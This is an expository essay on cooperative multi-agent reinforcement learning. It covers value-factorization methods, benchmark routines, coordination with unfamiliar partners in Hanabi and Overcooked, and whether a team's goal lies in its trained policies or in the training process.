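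Redundant equipment creates the same difficulty. In an appendix, Bhustali and colleagues analyze a game in which two agents each either repair a component or do nothing. VDN chooses "both repair" both when the system needs two working components and when one would be enough. QMIX also ranks the joint actions identically in the two systems. A single fixed ranking of an agent's actions cannot express "repair unless your partner does."

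### A table that misleads the scores

The errors happen to be harmless in the two-action game, but Son and colleagues built a game where they do harm. Two agents each choose from three actions. The team earns 8 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

An agent that plays its first action against a random partner averages −5.3, compared with −4 for either of the others. In the best additive fit, the first action therefore gets the lowest score. Son and colleagues also trained both methods on this game for 20,000 steps of random play:

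| Joint action | Reward | Best sum of scores | VDN as trained | QMIX as trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first action | 8 | −6.2 | −5.42 | −8.08 |
| Only one does | −12 | −4.9 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −8.08 |
| Neither does | 0 | −3.6 | −3.63 to −3.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Both teams end up with a reward of 0, and both estimates rank the pair worth 8 last or tied for last.

Son and colleagues attribute the failure to the restrictions on how the scores combine. This explains VDN's failure on random data, but only partly explains QMIX's. A monotonic mix could have assigned 8 to the best pair and −6 to every other pair, for a total squared error of 288. QMIX's training instead found a fit with an error of about 320, missing a better one that would have led the agents to the best pair.

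What the team learns also depends on its training data. If the partner chooses its first action with probability q, an agent's first action earns 20q − 12 on average and each of its other actions earns −12q. The first action has the higher average when q exceeds 3/8, and random play gives q = 1/3, just below that threshold. A team that already slightly favored the first action would have learned to prefer it.

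If the fitted estimate is off by at most δ for every joint action, the agents' separate choices lose at most 2δ compared with the best joint choice. *Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a version of this for agents that select among candidate actions. The bound is loose. It allows a loss of 1.5 in the two-action game, where VDN loses nothing, and about 28 in the three-action game, where VDN loses 8.

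In longer tasks the errors can also compound, because the target for one step includes the estimate for the next. Wang and colleagues built a two-state example in which VDN's estimates grow without limit when the data are uniformly random and the discount factor is above 0.8. They also proved that when the data come from the agents' own nearly greedy play, at least one stable set of scores leads to the best policy.

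### Fitting any table that allows separate choices

Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, trains an unrestricted network to estimate the joint value, then loosely fits a sum of scores to it. After an offset, the sum must match the joint value at the joint action the scores select, but elsewhere it only has to be at least as high. This worked on the three-action game, where the sum was 8.00 for the best pair and about 6.1 for one of the mismatches that actually earn −12. That error does no harm because the best pair still has the higher sum.

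QPLEX builds the IGM condition into the network instead. It first converts each agent's scores into advantages, Aᵢ = Qᵢ − max Qᵢ, which are zero for the agent's best action and negative for the rest. Leaving out some rescaling, the team estimate is

Q(h, a) = V(h) + Σ λᵢ(h, a) Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

with every weight λᵢ positive. Any departure from an agent's best action lowers the estimate, so the condition holds. But the weights can depend on the whole joint action, so the size of the drop can be anything. The loss is the same as for QMIX.

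With the earlier scores of 0.125 and 0.625, playing 0 has an advantage of −0.5. With V = 2, a weight of 4 when the agents' actions differ gives 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, and weights of 1 when both play 0 give 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. All four payoffs match exactly. The three-action table also works with V = 8, a gap of 1 between the first action and the others, and weights of 20 when one agent departs from the first action and 4 when both do.

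*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that QPLEX is more complicated than necessary. An offset plus a single positive weight times the sum of the advantages covers every estimate that satisfies the condition. Their method, QFIX, adds this as a thin layer on top of VDN or QMIX. In StarCraft battles and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, QFIX learned more stably than QPLEX and performed as well or better, with smaller mixing networks.

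Training may not find the right table even if the method can represent it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied which joint actions training can settle on. QPLEX stays at the best joint action once it reaches it, but it can also stay at certain worse ones.

Tao and colleagues address this by training in rounds. If one round settles on a joint action worth 5, the next round's target is the improvement over 5, and anything worse counts as zero. A pair of actions worth 8 then has a target of 3 in a table of zeros, so even a monotonic mix can identify it. They tested the method in a task with eight predators, where at least two had to capture prey together. Without a penalty for trying to capture prey alone, every method did well. As the penalty grew, agents trained with the existing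 methods learned to avoid capturing at all, while the multi-round method still performed best at the highest penalty. The method is less decentralized, though, because even at execution each agent's network takes in the previous round's joint action, and the system uses the joint value network to decide when to stop.

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) instead removed the restriction on QMIX's weights. An unrestricted mixer can fit the rewards perfectly even when the agents' scores favor the wrong actions. In the two-action game, suppose each agent has a score of 1 for playing 0 and a score of 0 for playing 1. A mixer that maps a total of 2 to 1, a total of 1 to 0 and a total of 0 to 2 then reproduces every payoff, but both agents play 0 and earn 1, when both playing 1 would earn 2.

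Hu and colleagues offer a proof that such fits are unstable when the agents explore nearly greedily. The proof conflicts with their own loss, which is a weighted sum of squared errors, so a perfect fit has the lowest possible loss and gradient descent would not move away from it. Their experiments are better evidence. On a version of the three-action table with 12 in place of 8, the unrestricted mixer recovered the payoffs and the agents chose the best pair, while agents trained with ordinary QMIX chose a pair with a payoff of 0. When combined with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, the unrestricted mixer also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on several StarCraft and simulated football tasks.

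Other methods give up scoring each agent separately or letting each agent choose separately. *PairVDN* (Buzzard, 2025) scores pairs of agents instead of individuals. It can represent team values that no monotonic mix can, but finding the best combination of actions requires a joint search. In a team of two, the only pairwise score is the whole payoff table. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) points out that dropping the IGM condition generally means searching for the best joint action at execution, often with an extra network. Dropping it preserves more of the team's value in training, but the agents no longer act on their own scores alone.

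### Whether a score is a member's goal

An agent trained with VDN acts to maximize its own score, which seems to be its share of the team's value and could be taken for its goal. Amato cautions that each score is "technically a utility and not a value function", because it doesn't estimate any particular expected return. In the two-action game, the score for playing 1 is 0.625, while the pair earns 2 and an agent averages 1 against a random partner.

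The size of the share is also arbitrary. Add 10 to both of agent 1's scores and subtract 10 from both of agent 2's:

| | Score for 0 | Score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, original | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Agent 2, original | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Agent 1, shifted | 10.125 | 10.625 |
| Agent 2, shifted | −9.875 | −9.375 |

Every sum is unchanged, so the loss is unchanged and both agents still play 1. These are the numbers wᵢ in the formula from Wang and colleagues. Nothing in the team's behavior or the rewards could show which division is correct. In real training runs, the division is accidental. In the VDN run on the three-action game, agent 2's scores averaged about 1.2 lower than agent 1's, although the two agents have identical roles in the game.

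This alone does not rule out that the scores are goals, because decision theorists allow the same freedom in an ordinary utility function, where adding a constant changes no preference. But it does mean that we cannot read the scores as amounts, for example by saying that agent 1 has a larger stake in the team's success.

In tasks with several states the freedom goes further. If all the agents can identify the state, the shift can be different in each one. Agent 1's scores could then be high in a state where the team is about to fail and low in one where it is about to succeed, with agent 2's scores making up the difference. An ordinary utility function would at least say which of those states agent 1 prefers. (When the agents observe different things, there is less freedom, because the shifts have to cancel for every combination of histories.)

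Methods with more flexible mixing leave even the gaps between scores undetermined. QPLEX can fit the two-action game with any positive gap by adjusting its weights. In the QTRAN run on the three-action game, agent 1's best action scored 5.9 higher than its next best, and agent 2's scored 1.9 higher.

### Whether the scores rank actions by their service to the team

Someone could defend the scores by relying only on their order and not on their amounts. Baisero and colleagues describe a score as representing merely an ordering over actions. On this view, agent 1 ranks action 1 above action 0 because playing 1 serves the team better, and this ranking is enough for the agent to have a goal.

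In VDN, the order of an agent's scores shows only how well its actions did on average with the partners in the training data. If those partners played 1 with probability q, the score for 1 minus the score for 0 is 3q − 1, the same expression that sets the direction of learning in critic-based training. With q = 0.2 for both agents, the scores become 0.44 for playing 0 and 0.04 for playing 1. Each agent now ranks 0 first, although the payoffs have not changed and the team still does best when both play 1.

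The order can also persist, for the same reason that both matching pairs are stable. If both agents rank action 0 first and pick a random action one time in ten, each plays action 1 in only 5 percent of rounds, so action 0 again does better in the new data. Either order accurately reflects which action served the team better, given what the partner was doing.

With QPLEX, an agent's ranking of its actions shows only which one is best. The weights can compensate for any differences among the other actions, so a disastrous action can score higher than a nearly perfect one as long as both score below the best. This matters if a fault disables an agent's best action after training. A VDN agent would fall back on the action that did next best with its training partners, while a QPLEX agent's second choice may be no better than a random one.

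## What the separate policies can do once training has ended

The frozen agents in the two-action game observe nothing, so they cannot respond to anything. Most trained teams receive observations and could use them to respond to an enemy's movements, a partner's choices or a change in the task. Whether they do so matters for locating the goal. If a team succeeds by replaying a routine, training fitted that routine to the reward, and the team's actions do not depend on how well the routine is working.

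### Winning battles by the clock

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how well a team can perform by following a routine. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular CTDE benchmark of 14 small battles against the game's built-in AI. They trained policies whose only inputs were the agent's identity and the current time step, though training still used the full state, as is usual in CTDE. For comparison, they trained other teams that also received the normal observations.

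The map names in the table describe the armies, so 8m_vs_9m pits eight marines against nine. Ellis and colleagues tested QMIX only on maps that MAPPO could not completely solve with these restricted inputs.

| Maps | Result with identity and time step only |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | MAPPO does as well as with observations |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | MAPPO and QMIX both do well, but clearly worse than with observations |
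| 2c_vs_64zg | MAPPO learns nothing, QMIX does well |
| MMM2 | QMIX does well |
| corridor, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z | Neither learns a good policy |

If a battle always starts the same way, and the same actions always have the same effects, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal. SMAC comes close to this, because the units and their starting positions never change.

The policies did have other help, because the environment handled part of the response to events. It gave each agent a list of the actions currently allowed, and an attack was allowed only if the enemy was in range. A policy could therefore favor attacking at every step, and the list would determine when an attack happened.

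These results show that a team can win many SMAC battles without observations, but not that ordinary teams ignore the observations they receive. Ellis and colleagues tested this by training a new network to reproduce the team value estimates of normally trained QMIX teams, with every feature of the battle hidden from the new network. For most of a battle, its error was only 5 to 10 percent of the average value. This is limited evidence that the teams ignore their observations, because if a team wins nearly every battle at about the same pace, elapsed time predicts its value well even if each action depends on what the agents see.

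### Benchmarks that require observation

The redesigned benchmark, SMACv2, draws unit types and starting positions at random for each battle and gives units more realistic sight and attack ranges. The policy that saw only the time step could not learn to play well on any of the new maps, including those where QMIX and MAPPO had high win rates. A team that wins at SMACv2 must therefore be responding to what it observes.

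An agent might still not need anything that only a teammate knows. Ellis and colleagues tested this with a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy was sure to keep seeing it. Teams came close to solving several maps when the other agents could see the enemy too, but struggled when they could not, and giving each of the others a 50 percent chance of seeing it barely helped. Hiding enemies made little difference while agents had a list of allowed actions, so the researchers had to remove the list as well.

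Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, created another version of SMAC with noisy observations and more varied starts. They argue that training with the true state can make agents too optimistic about what they will know. In Dec-Tiger, for example, a value function given the tiger's location assigns 20 to opening the safe door. But if one agent has heard the tiger on the left and the other has heard it on the right, opening the same door has an expected value of only −15, the same as before they listened.

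In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) audited 37 scenarios from common benchmarks. They trained MAPPO and IPPO teams with and without memory, using ten runs per method. Memory reliably improved the score in 16 scenarios. In the other 21, a policy that reacted only to its current observation did about as well, at least with these algorithms. Memory helped on all 12 StarCraft-style maps, old and new. This does not contradict the earlier results, because an agent can use memory just to keep track of time.

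Tessera and colleagues also estimated how much one agent's history helps predict a partner's action, beyond what the partner's own history predicts. The estimate exceeded their chance baseline in six of nine older StarCraft-style maps and two of three newer ones, so they suggest the newer design may not have increased the flow of private information. In Overcooked, the estimate exceeded the baseline in one of five fully observable layouts and nine of eleven layouts designed to hide information.

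These counts need caution because each agent acts only on its own history. Once that history is known, a partner's history can't help predict the agent's action, so the exact value should be zero. A positive estimate must come from an incomplete record of the agent's own history or from an extra input, such as a list of allowed actions. The measure may still track how closely the agents' situations are linked, which would explain the difference in Overcooked.

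A routine can also be the best that separate policies can do. In *AgentMixer* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues describe two agents that must cross by one of two passages. Their sizes change from episode to episode, and a passage has room for two small agents or one large one. A controller that sees both sizes sends two small agents down the shorter passage. The agents cannot see each other's size, so they may jam the passage if they imitate this controller. They do better by taking different passages whatever their sizes. This works only if they agree on who takes which passage, and training together lets them settle on that.

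### Partners from another training run

To see how much a team's performance depends on such arrangements, researchers train several teams separately with the same algorithm and then mix their members. The policies stay frozen, so any drop in performance comes from the change of teammates.

The standard test is Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They have a limited supply of hints to give each other about color or rank, and they try to play cards in the right order for a maximum of 25 points. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with each other.

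The failures came from incompatible conventions, which are arbitrary ways of acting that partners have agreed on. One agent hinted the fifth color to tell its partner to discard its first card, but a partner from another run took the hint to mean it should play its second card. The gap of more than 21 points overstates the effect of separate training alone, because the 12 agents also had four different network designs. A similar agent, which Hu and colleagues selected because it did well with partners it had not trained with, scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with partners that differed only in their random seed.

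Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found that teams trained with IPPO, which has no centralized critic, can also score much worse with unfamiliar partners than with the ones they trained with. In one of their tasks, four agents on a small grid must reach four different goals. IPPO teams scored 990 with their training partners and 77 with agents from other runs. Every agent could see the whole grid, so hidden information cannot explain the failure. There are 24 ways to assign four agents to four goals, and agents from different runs had learned different ones.

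### How arbitrary conventions arise

Hu and colleagues use a game to explain the problem. Two players each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 if both players choose the same one, the tenth pays 0.9 if both choose it, and a mismatch pays nothing. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1. Another pair has no reason to settle on the same one, so when members of different pairs meet, they match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Two strangers would do much better if both pulled the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

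The nine levers are symmetric, meaning that swapping their labels leaves the game unchanged. Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, uses such symmetries during training by giving each agent a randomly relabeled version of the game, so that agents cannot rely on an arbitrary label. A policy that always pulls one particular 1-point lever then averages only 0.11 in training too, while a policy that pulls the tenth lever earns 0.9. In Hanabi, the method shuffles the colors.

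The two-action game has no such symmetry, since both agents playing 1 gives a higher reward than both playing 0, but separate training can still produce incompatible partners. If half of the runs end with both agents playing 0 and half with both playing 1, the average reward is 1.5 with original partners but 0.75 with strangers, because half of the new pairs mismatch. Other-Play does not help because the game has no interchangeable labels to shuffle.

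### Closing the gap

Other-Play raised the Hanabi score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when Hu and colleagues also trained agents to predict whether their own cards were playable. The score with familiar partners stayed at about 24. The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with an existing agent trained only with copies of itself. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the existing agent. They lost all their lives in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 percent with the existing one.

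There is no sign that shared code inflated the earlier results, although agents trained with the same code may not really be strangers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied network design and training details in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Other-Play agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones. This evidence covers only one game and one method.

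Other-Play does not remove every convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play teams scored 23.98 with their own partners and 17.36 with strangers. The paper introduces an alternative, off-belief learning, which first trains an agent to take past actions only at face value, then builds further levels of interpretation on that common base. At the fourth level, its teams scored 23.38 with their own partners and 23.02 with strangers.

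More recently, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues nearly closed the gap in Hanabi by changing one setting of ordinary IPPO (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, 2025). Many algorithms give policies a small bonus, called an entropy bonus, for keeping their choices random. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus much larger, then had each trained agent always take its most probable action.

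| Players in Hanabi | Small bonus, own partners | Small bonus, strangers | Large bonus, own partners | Large bonus, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

They also proved that with a large enough bonus, idealized training converges to the same joint policy from every starting point. The two-action game shows how this works. With a bonus coefficient α, training stops moving agent 1's parameter θ when

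θ = (3q − 1) / α

and the same holds for agent 2 with p in place of q. For α above 0.75, only one pair of probabilities satisfies both equations. With α = 1, both agents end up playing 1 about 80 percent of the time, even if they start at 0.2, from where ordinary training leads to two 0s. If each then always takes its more probable action, the pair earns 2, and so does any pair of strangers trained the same way.

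A large bonus does not work everywhere. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap only by making the bonus so large that the agents no longer learned to play well. They also describe a simple game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which it is, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up some points to show Bob the pet, or end the game for 1 point. A pair trained together can agree on what the light means and score 10, but strangers with opposite codes score −10. If showing the pet takes away 3 points, a large bonus leads agents to show it and score 7. If it takes away 8, showing the pet could still score 2, but Bob guesses so randomly during training that Alice learns to end the game for 1 point instead.

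Another approach is to train with more varied partners. In a method called state-blocked coordination, Kang and colleagues penalized partners for entering certain places, which forced them into different habits, and trained an agent with those partners and with copies of itself.

| Overcooked layout | IPPO, own partners | IPPO, strangers | State-blocked, own partners | State-blocked, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
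| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |

On the four-goal task, the method raised the score with unfamiliar partners from 77 to 957. It also scored best with human partners in a study of 40 people.

These methods prepare agents before they meet. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a method that lets independently trained agents observe each other's attention while they act. Two agents that must pick the same card can agree on one during execution, even with no other way to communicate.

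### What failure with strangers shows

The experiments do not support the conclusion that a team which fails with strangers had only habits and never a goal. The team's habits may be incompatible with the strangers' habits even if they share a goal. For example, a driver used to keeping left and a driver used to keeping right may collide on a narrow road, although both want to arrive safely.

In four-player Hanabi, teams trained with either a smaller or a larger entropy bonus scored above 24 with their own partners, but with strangers the smaller-bonus teams scored 0.31 and the larger-bonus teams scored 24.10. It is more plausible that the larger bonus changed which conventions the teams learned than that it gave them a goal, since it barely changed how well they played with their own partners. Failure with strangers therefore doesn't seem to mean that a team has no goal.

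Coordinating with unfamiliar partners does not prove that an agent has a goal either. An agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever can work with any partner trained by the same method, and it does so by following a fixed rule.

The experiments show that competence can be tied to a particular team. The IPPO agents in the four-goal task had learned parts that fit together, rather than each acquiring a general ability to raise the team's reward, and a part from one team was of little use in another. This counts against locating the goal in a single member, but it leaves open whether the original team had a goal. Unlike most of these agents, a driver would probably change sides after a near miss. Whether frozen policies can make a similar adjustment depends on how they respond when something goes wrong.

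### Faults, lost teammates and changed tasks

How a team responds to a fault depends partly on which cues its members act on. Tessera and colleagues added noise to the observations of trained teams in two tasks where agents move to landmarks. Performance fell further in the task where the agents' actions had depended more on current observations. A routine that depends little on current observations can therefore protect a team against bad sensors, but it may fail if the task changes.

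Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, interfered directly with the agents' habits. They first measured how much Hanabi players rely on conventions by comparing how often played cards failed with how often they should fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Agents at the first level of off-belief learning failed 1.57 percentage points less often than predicted, and agents at the fifth level failed 21.68 points less often. Human players from an online community that teaches its own conventions failed 26.16 points less often.

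They then blocked fifth-level agents from playing a card in situations where a convention normally applied, so the agents had to take their next-best action. Blocking plays in one such situation lowered the score only slightly more than blocking equally common plays at random, because the agents partly made up for it in other situations. Blocking several together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the separate losses added up to 0.77. The agents had no new training, so their policies must already have contained other ways to reach a good score. But these alternatives overlapped, and the team could not replace all the blocked plays at once.

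A lost or broken teammate is a harder disturbance, because it can put the remaining agents in situations that never arose in training. Suppose the two-action game repeats many times and each agent sees its partner's last move. In training, both agents learn to play 1, but agent 2 later breaks and plays 0 forever. Agent 1 would then earn 1 per round if it switched to 0 and nothing if it kept playing 1. With a working partner, though, a policy that would switch and one that wouldn't both earn 2. If training rarely included a partner that played 0, agent 1 had little reason to learn one response rather than the other, and we cannot tell which it learned from the team's high score.

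Trained policies can score much lower when their teammates are replaced. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* reports that Other-Play agents scored 12.18 in teams that included one or two bots trained to imitate human play, about half their usual score. Training with unusual partners can help. On Overcooked's Counter Circuit layout, Kang and colleagues found that their agent's score with strangers fell from 168 to 38 when they left partners with forced habits out of training. The frozen policy could cope with an unfamiliar partner only because training had required it.

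The same applies to visible changes in the task. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained agents on many generated Overcooked kitchens, leaving out the five standard ones. On those five, the agents did better with unfamiliar partners than agents that earlier methods had trained on each kitchen separately. Such agents can respond to a new layout because they see it. They would not observe a change in the reward alone, like the payoff swap in the two-action game, so only retraining could alter what they do.

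### What members' internal states contain

An agent that keeps track of its teammates can behave the same way as one that follows a well-fitted routine. A more direct test than watching behavior is to train a small separate predictor, called a probe, to recover a fact such as a teammate's position from the agent's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the internal state contains that information, but the agent may not use it.

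Tessera and colleagues also measured whether an agent's memory helps predict its next action once its current observation is known. It did in all 37 scenarios, including the 21 where memory did not reliably improve the score. The measure does not show what the memory contained, however, and some of it may have been of no use to the team.

In one of their tasks, a speaker sees which landmark is the target but cannot move, while a listener can move but learns about the target only from the speaker's messages. The speaker's past behavior helped predict the listener's actions more than in the other two tasks they compared. To do well, the listener needs information about the current target that only the speaker can observe.

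Some training methods require the networks to represent something about a partner or its messages, and in two studies, agents trained this way worked better with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents to predict whether their own cards were playable, which the agents had to work out partly from their partners' hints. Even without Other-Play, this raised the score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 17.65. Kang and colleagues trained their agents to predict a partner's next action, and removing that training lowered the score with unfamiliar partners on Counter Circuit from 168 to 142.

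Finding the team's objective inside a member would be harder. A probe has to be trained on contrasting cases, and in most of these experiments the reward function never changes, so there are no cases with a different objective. The two-action game could provide a contrast if the payoffs sometimes swapped and each agent received a signal indicating which version applied. An agent that learned to play 1 in one version and 0 in the other would have to use the signal, and in a longer game a probe might find the signal in the agent's memory. That would show that the agent keeps track of which payoffs apply, but an agent could do this with two fixed rules, one for each signal, without representing the payoffs themselves.

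## The case that the goal lies in the training process

The best-developed argument that a team's goal lies in its training, rather than in the frozen policies, rests on a definition of agency that researchers can check by experiment, at least in principle.

### The retraining test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "agent" more strictly than reinforcement learning researchers usually do. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit qualifies, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that blocks a pipe because it happens to fit is not an agent, since it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

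The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it reaches the chosen side only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

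To make this a procedure, Kenton and colleagues separate what happens in one episode from the rules behind it, which they call mechanisms. The mouse's move and the cheese it finds belong to an episode. The mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese are mechanisms. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and checks whether the policy changes. A variable counts as a decision only if it also stops adapting when it no longer has any effects. A variable counts as a goal only if it still matters to the policy when nothing further depends on it. The cheese passes the goal test, but the mouse's position fails because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position had no bearing on the cheese.

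The timing of the change is crucial. A pre-policy intervention happens before the system settles on a policy, so the policy can take it into account. A post-policy intervention comes after the policy is fixed, so the policy stays the same even if it has become a bad one. In a learning system, a pre-policy intervention applies in every episode, and the experimenter examines the policy once learning has converged. A post-policy intervention alters a single episode after convergence.

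Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. Suppose someone rebuilds a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the learned policy in general is not, because it is frozen and would be different only if someone retrained it.

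### A team under the test

Conclusions about the goal of a team trained with a centralized critic depend on which parts of the training system one tests. Kenton and colleagues analyze a single actor and its critic in a one-step task. The critic's objective is to estimate the reward accurately, and the actor's is to get a high estimate from the critic. If an action starts leading to a different state, the critic adapts directly, while the actor adapts only because the critic's estimates have changed. Modeling the critic as the only agent would lead to the wrong conclusion that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. In a simpler diagram that leaves the critic out, the system appears as one agent pursuing the reward.

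A team's policies depend on a centralized critic during training. A change in the payoffs alters the team's actions only through the critic and the policies together, so once engineers discard the critic, changing the payoffs no longer changes what the team does.

In the two-action game, the procedure holds one agent fixed while the other learns. Suppose agent 2 chooses its action by tossing a fair coin. With the original payoffs, agent 1 earns an average of 1 for playing 1 and 0.5 for playing 0, so it learns to play 1. Swapping the payoffs for the two matching pairs also swaps these averages, so agent 1 learns to play 0 instead. Its action is therefore a decision aimed at the team reward, if its training counts as part of the system. The same holds for agent 2.

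The procedure is less helpful for deciding how many agents there are. It groups decisions by the goals they serve, so it assigns the actions of two teammates who share a reward to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues found this with a human and a robot that share a goal, and they call the result incorrect. Their proof requires separate agents to have separate goals, and a team with a single reward doesn't meet that requirement. The procedure can therefore show that training a team is goal-directed, but we need a different test to tell whether the team itself acts as one agent.

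### Swapping the payoffs

In ordinary training both members learn at once, and then the outcome of a payoff swap depends on where they start. After the swap, two 0s pay 2 and two 1s pay 1, so the expected team reward is pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). Its slope with respect to p is

q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2

The threshold for playing 1 has moved from one third to two thirds. The table shows where training ends when both agents start with the same probability of playing 1.

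| Starting probability | Original payoffs | Swapped payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Two 0s, reward 1 | Two 0s, reward 2 |
| 0.5 | Two 1s, reward 2 | Two 0s, reward 2 |
| 0.8 | Two 1s, reward 2 | Two 1s, reward 1 |

Suppose the team has already learned to play 1 and someone then swaps the payoffs. If the policies are frozen, the pair keeps playing 1 and earns 1. The same happens if training continues from where it stopped, because with q near 1 the slope is near +1, so training pushes each agent further toward the action it already takes. But if the engineers restart training from p = q = 0.5, the slope is −0.5, so both agents learn to play 0 and the team earns 2.

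Whether the goal lies in the training process therefore depends on what that process includes. Swapping the payoffs changes which actions the team learns when training restarts from a fair coin, but not when it restarts from 0.2 or 0.8. The formal results in *Discovering Agents* assume that the system has a unique solution under every intervention, but the two-action game has two stable pairs. The test therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies the learning rule and the starting point.

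Kenton and colleagues seem to mean restarting training, since their changes hold in every episode. In the thermostat example, the designers also start over. Restarting training is a sensible way to find out why a team has its policies, but a developer who plans to update a deployed team needs to know about continued training instead.

Continued training can still pass the test, which requires only that some change in the world would alter the policy. If two 1s gave the team a reward of −1 and two 0s gave it 2, the slope would be q − 2, which is always negative, and further training would eventually move the pair to two 0s. The frozen pair would not respond to this change or any other. But the example also shows that a process can pass the test with only a modest goal, since training improves on the policies it already has and may stop at a reward of 1 when 2 is available.

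Training history has lasting effects in larger systems too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained single agents to reach an object of a given color and shape in a maze. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, giving 108 agents, and tested which of two objects each agent went to first. Preferences learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second object lacked. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could significantly change what an agent preferred.

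The process can also include the engineers. If they notice that the reward has dropped from 2 to 1 and start over, the engineers and the team together adapt to the swap, just as the designers and the thermostat do. Kenton and colleagues accept that the classification depends on which variables a modeler includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines a thermometer, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. The blueprint is the decision when the model includes all three variables. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different scale would have led to a different thermometer.

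Much the same could happen with a trained team. Suppose a modeler leaves the training run out of the diagram but still lets the policies differ whenever training would have made them differ. The modeler will then label the members' actions as decisions, and the goal will appear to belong to the team, even though the experiment is the same. The retraining test shows that the policies depend on the reward through training, but it does not settle whether the goal belongs to training or to the trained team.

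### Functions that come from selection

Philosophers of biology connect a system's purpose to its past in a different way. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. On selected-effects accounts, pumping is the function because it led hearts to spread through populations, while the sound was a side effect.

In 1973, Larry Wright proposed roughly that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. This definition is too broad. In Christopher Boorse's counterexample, a gas leak in a hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead tied functions to a history of selection, in which earlier versions of a trait were copied because of what they did. Their account excludes the leak because it has no such history.

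Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, extends this idea to trained systems. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback can establish functions as natural selection does. In both cases, something produces effects, and feedback from the environment determines which features persist. On this view, agent 1's habit of playing 1 in the two-action game has the function of helping to produce the matching pair of actions with a payoff of 2. After the payoff swap, the habit remains but no longer has the effect that led training to preserve it. This account explains, as the retraining test does not, why it seems right to say that the frozen pair is now doing badly.

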